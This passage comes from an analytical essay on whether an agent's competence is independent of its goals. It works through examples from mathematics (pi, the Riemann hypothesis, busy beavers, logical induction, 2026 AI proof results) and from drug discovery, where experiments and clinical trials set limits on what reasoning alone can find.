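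Learning from examples doesn't remove the need for such choices. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant imagines a system that learns from human answers to clear-cut questions and then answers the unclear ones correctly. The participant asks where the system got its information about human values if the unclear questions depend on them. Another replies that the information came from assuming that a true boundary exists. For carbon-14, there may be no such boundary until someone chooses one.

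Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that goals tend to change as intelligence increases, though not necessarily towards one final goal. They reason that an agent expresses its goal in terms of the things it thinks exist, and that more intelligent agents tend to adopt better theories of what exists. A new theory seldom contains an exact copy of the old one, so translating the goal usually distorts it a little, and there is no neutral way to measure which translation distorts it least. The critics think that an interest in paperclips, for example, fits best with roughly human-level intelligence.

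This argument is more about which goals intelligent agents are likely to have than which goals they could have. It could still count against Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, since he accepts that special difficulty in keeping a goal would be evidence against that form. The difficulty seems small for diamond, because chemists before and after the discovery of the nucleus would have picked out the same stones. An agent that made diamonds for pay would also face the carbon-14 question, because it would have to guess which atoms the aliens would pay for, but it could ask them, whereas an agent that wanted diamond for its own sake might have nobody to ask. The critics' argument is stronger for goals about things that disappear from better theories, as ghosts have.

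## Computing pi, proving conjectures and other mathematical goals

An agent with a mathematical goal never has to reinterpret that goal when its picture of the world changes, because no discovery about matter would change, for example, the digits of pi. An agent with a goal about diamond might have to, since a new theory of physics could change what counts as diamond. The mathematical agent also needs no observations or experiments, because what it wants to know usually follows from axioms (basic assumptions) that it can write down at the start. The only knowledge it lacks is the results of reasoning it hasn't done yet.

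This makes mathematics a good test of goal-independent competence. In principle, a complete world model would already contain the answers to mathematical questions, because it would have to predict how every machine behaves, including a computer that prints the digits of pi or searches for a counterexample to a conjecture. An ideal reasoner would know every consequence of its beliefs, so it could act on most mathematical goals immediately. A real agent can believe all the right axioms and still not know whether a conjecture is true.

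### Bets on statements that nobody has proved

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose output we don't know. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical, and only observation will help. If the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, our uncertainty is logical, and we could find the answer ourselves by thinking for longer.

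Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every true statement about the digits of pi logically follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a partial solution, logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. Traders can buy or sell shares in any mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a slow program proves theorems one after another. The prices are acceptable if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Polynomial time here means that the number of steps the strategy takes on day n grows no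 faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for every large n. A trader who sold one share in each of these statements would collect 30 cents per share and, judging by the digits calculated so far, pay out $1 on about one share in ten. The trader would make an average of 20 cents per share, with no limit on the total profit, so these prices would not be acceptable. The price has to settle at about 10 cents unless some efficient trader can predict the digits.

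To find acceptable prices, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into a single one, with a cap on how much each can lose. Every day, it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. These prices reflect patterns long before the slow program reaches the relevant proofs. For example, if a computer program only ever gives outputs in a certain range, the market learns this without running the program on every input.

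Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also doesn't choose what to reason about, and that choice may be most of the work for an agent with a difficult mathematical goal.

### The digits of pi

Bostrom's examples of simple final goals include calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely. This goal requires very little further knowledge, because the method is public. The most efficient one known, according to the magazine Plus, is the Chudnovsky algorithm, which adds up the terms of the series

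1/π = 12 × Σ (−1)ᵏ · (6k)! · (13591409 + 545140134k) / ((3k)! · (k!)³ · 640320^(3k + 3/2)),

where k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. Each term adds about 14 correct digits. With fast methods for multiplying large numbers, calculating n digits takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n(log n)³.

The record for computing pi is 314 trillion digits, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The website StorageReview and the chip maker Micron reached it after nearly 110 days on one server, an average of about 33 million digits a second. Computing ten times as many digits would take about 12 times as much work, or 3.7 years on the same machine if it had enough storage. Progress has mostly come from better hardware. Google used a fleet of cloud computers to reach 100 trillion digits in 2022, according to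 StorageReview's report on the record.

The agent can also check its results with little computation. Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* explains that pi, unlike other constants, has a verification method that avoids a second full calculation. One known formula gives the base-16 digits at a chosen position without computing all the earlier ones.

Greater intelligence would not help much with computing pi. Any method has to write down n digits, which takes at least n steps, so a better algorithm could at most remove the logarithmic factor and speed up each step. As with counting sand, the agent knows how to do the job from the start, and nearly all the effort goes into doing it.

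### Conjectures without a known method

Computing power alone may not be enough to settle a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they can be. Computers have checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros, so such a search can't prove the hypothesis, though it could refute it.

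If a proof exists, an agent can in principle find it by listing every possible text in order of length and checking whether each one is a valid proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, so finding the proof this way would take a finite amount of computation, but more than any agent could ever perform.

An agent trying to prove a conjecture can make progress by proving special cases first or borrowing a method from a related problem, which an agent searching for a particular hash cannot do. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier setting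 that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for the whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the argument needed.

Such an agent can at least tell when it has succeeded, which a diamond maker might not be able to do. In the programming language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

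Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, which may not be the one people care about. A related issue arose with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

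### Busy beavers and Chaitin's constant

For some mathematical goals, no general method can exist. The best-known examples involve Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A machine with n states follows a fixed table. For each state and symbol, the table lists either what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or an instruction to halt. The busy beaver value S(n) is the most steps that any machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, starting on a blank tape.

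The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the fifth is 47,176,870, the first new value in over 40 years. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, but most of them behave like some other machine. As Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), the proof lists 181,385,789 of them and determines whether each one halts. Showing that a machine never halts takes an argument, because running it can only show that it halts. The collaboration wrote the proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

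No program can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, it could also decide whether any given machine halts, by running the machine for S(n) steps, because a machine still going after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all machines.

Six states are much harder than five. S(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), so nobody could write out its digits. One six-state machine, nicknamed Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5 and rounds down. It halts only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Finding S(6) requires determining whether this ever happens.

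ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot settle whether some Turing machines with enough states ever halt. A machine can search through everything that follows from ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC cannot prove this. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson designed a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, and others have since done it with fewer than 750. An agent could adopt stronger axioms that settle the question, but it would have to trust them without proof.

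The agent can still hold sensible beliefs about such a machine. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only when someone proved a statement, its prices would measure how provable the statement is, not how likely it is to be true. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares under every combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. In each combination, either a statement or its negation is true, so a share in the statement and a share in its negation are together worth $1. If the two prices added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy both shares for a certain gain. The prices must therefore approach a total of $1, and a statement can have a price above zero even if ZFC can neither prove nor refute it.

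Chaitin's constant, Ω, is the probability that a computer program written by tossing coins eventually halts. It is the sum

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|)

over all programs p that halt, where |p| is the length of the program in bits and no program is the beginning of a longer one. Anyone who knew the first n bits of Ω could work out which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total each time one halted. Once the total reached the number given by those n bits, no other program of n bits or fewer could halt, because it would push the total above Ω. Enough bits would therefore settle any conjecture that a program can test by searching for a counterexample, though the calculation would take absurdly long.

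Gregory Chaitin, who defined the constant, proved that any fixed set of axioms can determine only a limited number of its bits. An agent that wanted the next 20 bits would have to guess, with about one chance in a million of being right. Like the number of grains of sand on a beach in 1500, the answer is short, but there is no reliable way to learn it. An agent paid to find those bits would do no better, so the example does not count against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

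An agent may not know in advance whether its goal has a solution. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours we need to paint a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that it may be independent of the axioms of ZFC. If so, an agent that wanted a proof from those axioms could no more succeed than one that wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, but it might search for centuries before it found that out.

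### How far general models have come

Until recently, general AI models could do little research-level mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is far too large for the corrections to explain.

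Problems with no known answer are a harder test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting, all open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each attempted every problem once. They had up to 72 hours and $300 for each conjecture, which they had to prove or disprove in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

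Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each, but proved another in only one of three. The successful attempts were cheap, but Epoch spent over $220,000 in total, mostly on problems that Astra never solved. The learning cost of a particular conjecture is hard to estimate in advance.

These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof and then fail to write it in Lean. This often happens because Lean's library lacks results that mathematicians take for granted. For example, an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The limit on spending probably lowers the scores too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of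 the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

That release was one of several large results in 2026.

| Date | Result | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI announces a disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians checked the proof |
| 8 September | OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Lean accepted the code, which does not match the paper |
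| 6 October | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results | About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs soon afterwards |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists mathematically | Five physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Several independent programs accepted the code |

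International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. That is about one group of results for every eleven problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results followed one fixed procedure. The few exceptions include work on the zeros of the zeta function.

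Nobody outside OpenAI had verified the collection when it came out. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The Lean proofs are better evidence than the rest, though they don't show that a result is new or important.

The evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger, even though the proof is 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which specialists had already vetted. Several proof checkers then accepted the argument. Two of these checkers have been formally proved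 unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

Few people had expected the proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But the proof doesn't show what an AI system can do alone, since Alpöge contributed one of the main ideas.

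### General learning or practice in mathematics

This progress would support goal-independent competence more if the skill came from learning about the world in general than if it came from training aimed at mathematics. One way to check is to compare general models with specialised ones. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof only to prove theorems. It attempted millions of problems in Lean and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, with 28 points out of 42. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that one of the company's general-purpose models scored 35 in 2025, enough for gold.

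OpenAI also credits the disproof of the unit distance conjecture to "a new general-purpose reasoning model". Specialised systems have succeeded on some Erdős problems too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a proof-search agent that settled nine of the 353 Erdős statements available in Lean at the time. Many of those statements were easier than the 68 that Bloom selected, so the agent's success rate cannot be compared directly with Astra's.

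General models can therefore match or beat a system that does nothing but mathematics. However, a model that can be used for many purposes may still have practised a great deal of mathematics. AI companies have good reason to provide this practice, because a computer can check the answers. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech business report, describes verified proofs as ideal training material for new models at a time when good human text is running out. Comparing AlphaProof with general models cannot show whether the general models' results come from general ability or from mathematical practice. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without that practice and compare the results.

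If general learning was enough for the models, an agent built to make paperclips could take up mathematics with little extra training, much as goal-independent competence predicts. If the models needed special practice, the same agent might make paperclips well but prove theorems poorly, even with an excellent model of the physical world. It could still learn to prove them using only computing power, by practising once it knows its goal. AlphaProof practised this way on the hardest Olympiad problems, generating variants of each problem and training on them before solving the original.

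The models also benefited from a large mathematical literature. According to Scientific American, experts who studied ten results OpenAI announced in August found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that "ten Balabans" could have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

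A model trained on human text knows a lot of mathematics partly because people have pursued mathematical goals for thousands of years. An objective that nobody has pursued would have no literature, so an agent pursuing it would have to develop the methods itself, even if it were as intelligent as the systems that have proved theorems.

It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". According to Understanding AI, models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the time each test takes matters. A computer can check most proofs in minutes or hours, so an agent can learn from millions of attempts, but it could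 not practise this way for a goal whose tests each take months of laboratory work.

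## Finding a drug when no existing data contains the answer

The search for new drugs routinely involves tests that take months. Nobody has recorded whether a new compound slows a disease, just as nobody has recorded how many grains of sand are on a beach, but someone with the means could find out either one. A thousand machines can count sand a thousand times as fast as one, but giving a drug to a thousand patients for a day doesn't show what it does to one patient over three years.

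An agent with a good general world model would already know most published chemistry and biology. How much longer it would need to find a drug depends on how much it could work out from existing data, and people who write about AI disagree sharply about this.

### From target to clinical trial

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to drive the disease. An agent can do much of the work of choosing a target by reading, because the results of decades of genetic and laboratory studies are public. The next steps are to find a compound that affects the target, improve it, and test it in animals and then in people. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated how long each of these later stages takes and what share of projects pass it, largely from the records of big drug companies. The years and success rates below are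 theirs.

| Stage | Years | Success rate | What reasoning over existing data can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a compound that affects the target | 1 | 80% | Rank compounds so that chemists test fewer |
| Improve its strength and remove obvious faults | 1.5 | 75% | Cut the number of rounds of synthesis and cell tests |
| Balance strength, absorption and safety | 2 | 85% | The same, less reliably |
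| Test for poisoning in animals | 1 | 69% | Little, since the animals must take the drug for weeks or months |
| Phase I: safety and dose in a few people | 1.5 | 54% | Little |
| Phase II: first real test of benefit in patients | 2.5 | 34% | Pick better targets, so that fewer drugs fail |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% | Design better trials |
| Review by regulators | 1.5 | 91% | Speed up the analysis and paperwork |

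The stages add up to 13.5 years, and about one project in 24 ends with an approved drug. BIO, an American industry body, later estimated that only 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I between 2011 and 2020 would be approved, compared with 11.7% in the table. It put the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years rather than 8.

Even if pure thought could replace everything that comes before the trials, the agent would still need eight years by the figures in the table, making it only 1.7 times as fast. It could raise its chances by running many projects at once. At today's speeds, an agent that ran one project after another would need about 125 years on average to get one approved drug, while an agent with 72 independent projects would have a 95% chance of at least one within 13.5 years. But extra projects would not shorten any single trial. Some of the trial time is spent recruiting patients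 and getting permissions, which depends on other people's cooperation, and some is spent waiting for the disease to get better or worse.

The low success rate in Phase II suggests that earlier data are a poor guide to whether a drug will work. By then a company has years of results from cells and animals, yet about two drugs in three fail at this stage. Some fail for commercial reasons, but many don't work in patients.

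One recent drug shows that AI can shorten the search for a candidate but not the trials needed to test it. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, chose a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and designed a compound to block the protein. By the company's account, it had a candidate about 18 months after choosing the target, compared with the four and a half years given in the table. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then reported a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could breathe out had risen by about 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by about 20 on a placebo. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so it is uncertain, and a larger and longer trial is needed to settle whether the drug works.

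### Rounds and the time each one takes

The total time T for a series of experiments is the number of rounds that have to follow one another, R, times the time per round, t:

T = R × t.

Suppose exactly one of about a million compounds works and each test takes six months. The agent could mix half of the compounds together and test the mixture to find out which half contains the active one. Repeating this would halve the number of candidates each round, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so the agent would need 20 rounds, or ten years. Or it could test all the compounds separately at the same time, which would take only six months but require about a million tests.

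By designing the mixtures cleverly, the agent could finish in six months with only 20 tests, saving nine and a half years of waiting. It would assign each compound a 20-digit binary number. The first mixture would contain every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each test result would give one digit of the active compound's number.

The shortcut can fail, though, when more than one compound works. Suppose there are eight compounds and three mixtures, and compounds 5 (101 in binary) and 2 (010) both work. All three mixtures then test positive, which gives 111, so the agent picks compound 7, which does nothing. The slow method would have found one of the two active compounds, because it always keeps a group that contains at least one. A mixture of half a million compounds would also contain very little of each, and some of the compounds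 would probably kill the cells.

Random errors also make the shortcut unreliable. If each test is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. Running every test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 86%, and since the repeats can run in parallel, they add expense but no time. If the agent instead tests a million compounds separately, and 1% of the useless ones test positive by accident, it gets about 10,000 false positives along with the one real result. Retesting the positives leaves about 100 false ones, and a third round leaves about one. The search therefore takes three or four rounds, or up to two years. Repeats do not remove errors that recur, such as when a compound clumps together or glows and gives the same false result every time.

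Effects that nobody thought to test for are worse, because none of the 20 answers is relevant to them. A compound that works in a dish may damage the liver, and the agent may have to start again with another. A trial can also miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has a 26% chance of producing at least one case. With 30,000 people, the chance is 95%. If the harm takes two years to appear, the trial has to last at least two years, however many people take part.

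Other searches need many rounds because each round builds on the last. In directed evolution, chemists mutate a protein, keep the variant that works best and mutate that one. *Teaching AI to Invent Enzymes Nature Never Imagined* points out that the method also needs a starting protein with at least a trace of the desired activity. A protein with 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants that differ in one position. Suppose the best version differs in five positions, and each change helps only after the ones before it. The chemists can find it in five rounds with 28,500 tests in all. To find it in one round, they would have to test all of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ variants with five changes. A model that predicted good combinations could save some rounds if its predictions were accurate for proteins nobody had made.

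The search for a drug is a counterexample to goal-independent competence because it requires waiting for data from patients, but it is not a counterexample to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The agent's model of the world might be just as good for finding a drug as for making paperclips, except that it lacks the facts that only patients can provide.

### How far thought can replace experiments

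Yudkowsky made a well-known case for the power of thought in *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, humans are much cleverer than today and receive a message from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit per second. From a few pictures sent ten years apart, they work out much of that universe's physics. Eventually they trick the slow-witted senders into mixing some vials that arrive in the mail, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

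He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Finding one compound in a million therefore takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers. But a single photograph contains millions of bits, so this limit seems to allow a lot to be learned from one.

The blogger titotal (2023) disputed the claim about the apple, and a rough calculation supports the objection. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for that distance differ by less than the width of an atom, so the video cannot be used to tell which theory is right, or even that gravity weakens with distance. Some defenders reply that the equations of general relativity fit into a very short computer program, so an ideal reasoner would soon reach them by trying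 simple theories. They may be right, and Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's. But considering a theory is different from knowing that it is true, and an agent looking for a drug could likewise have the right compound on its list from the start and still have to find out which one it is.

Yudkowsky's statement of the limit includes the condition that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Even all the biological data in the world would tell an agent little about an untested drug if little of that data depended on what the drug does.

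Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued the other side in the same year. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, and says no mind could learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster computer does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but he expects little to happen the day after a superhuman AI appears.

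Computer simulation does not avoid the wait. A human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms, and simulations that follow each atom usually advance about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 1.6 million years to simulate one second of one cell's life. The simulation would also need the starting position of every atom. Cruder simulations are much faster, but as Kelly points out, someone has to check them against real cells, which takes as long as the cells take.

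Kelly's essay is more convincing about the speed of a single experiment than about the number of experiments an AI would need. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to account for both speed and number in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when other things are in short supply. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world almost at once and the view that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with little to do. He lists the speed of cells and animals as one limit, but still expects AI to speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10.

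Part of Amodei's argument is that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group to tell a drug that helps 60% of patients from a treatment that helps 50%, but only about 17 if the drug helps 90%. An agent that found much better drugs could therefore run much smaller trials, although each patient would still have to take the drug for as long as before. Discovering drugs at ten times the rate also doesn't require developing each one ten times faster, since many projects can run at once. Some readers think Amodei is too cautious, because a superintelligence might find ways around obstacles that look fixed to us.

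In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower progress. They argue that in many fields AI has to learn from real-world use, where mistakes have serious consequences, so it can't improve as quickly as programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Their main example is self-driving cars, which improved over many years of cautious driving. Drug trials fit the argument even better, because the law limits what anyone may try on a patient. But the argument applies less well to early drug discovery, where a mistake usually ruins only a plate of cells.

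### What AI has done in biology so far

Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, in a few hours. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures, many of which had taken a laboratory months or years to measure. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured. These predictions replaced experiments, but only after scientists had spent about 50 years doing the experiments AlphaFold learned from. There is no comparable archive of how patients respond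 to compounds that nobody has made.

Models that predict how cells respond to a change have done less well. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of them, including five trained on large collections of single-cell data, on predicting how switching on two genes at once would change the activity of all the other genes. None beat a rule that adds up the effects of switching on each gene alone. If one raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit and the other raises it by 2, the rule predicts 3. The rule cannot predict unexpected effects of combining two changes, so a model that does no better offers little warning of the surprises that ruin drugs. Newer models may have improved, and experiments on more kinds of cells should help them.

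AI systems have been more successful at designing molecules. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which two of its models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs, and found working binders for 14 of 15 targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of one model's designs for a target called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier competition for people. The models may have benefited from what researchers learned from that competition. Laboratory testing still takes weeks, and a protein that sticks to its target in a dish may do nothing useful in a body.

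The thinking between experiments has become very fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude analysed the raw measurements of a chemical sample in less than 25 minutes, while the laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. If a round consists of four days of analysis and six weeks of waiting for cells, instant analysis would shorten it by only about 9%.

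Automated laboratories can shorten the rest of the round when the experiment is quick. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's binders, wants AI systems to send designs to such a laboratory and learn from the results, and it has an obvious commercial interest in this. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar experiment in which GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the cost fell by 40%. These reactions take hours, so GPT-5 could learn from thousands of results and soon try again.

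Most laboratory work is harder to automate than mixing liquids. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. That does not show how much of the skill an agent could learn from text.

No drug discovered by AI had full approval in the United States as of August 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells AI training. This is weak evidence about how good the drugs are, because a project that started in 2020 and moved at the usual speed would not finish until 2033.

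### An enzyme in a database

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery made by searching existing data. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company had set up its own biology laboratory that spring to test whether general AI models could speed up discoveries of this kind. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

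In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked Claude to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents searched 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed an unusual reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, and a second gene of unknown function. Anthropic named this genetic system ART and estimated that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search.

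The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic says Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and the second gene as parts of a larger system. Yoon and colleagues also found that the virus produces a lot of RNA from the repeats during infection.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* relays his account from the New York Times. Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had used data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic says Claude found the same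 data on its own. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what the models learned in training, so the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

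Even if Anthropic is right on every point, comparing 21 hours with four years exaggerates AI's advantage. Mestre's group did more in those four years than search for a pattern, and it started with four years' less published research. If Mestre's data did reach the model, the search is hardly evidence of independent discovery. Either way, the pattern was already in the databases, where an agent or a person could find it without a new experiment.

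Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the function of ART remains unknown, although Anthropic thinks its first experiments suggest that scientists could program ART as they do CRISPR. Human scientists carried out all of those experiments. They now have to find out in the laboratory what ART does and whether it can edit genes at all. Any treatment based on it would then go through the same years of trials as other drugs.

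## Laboratory and manual work learned from text

Nobody has written down everything a good technician can do. A language model may therefore know the published literature well and still lack some of the knowledge laboratory work requires. The same may be true of cooking, surgery and car repair. If so, an agent that learned about the world from text would be better prepared for some goals than others.

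### Beginners in a laboratory

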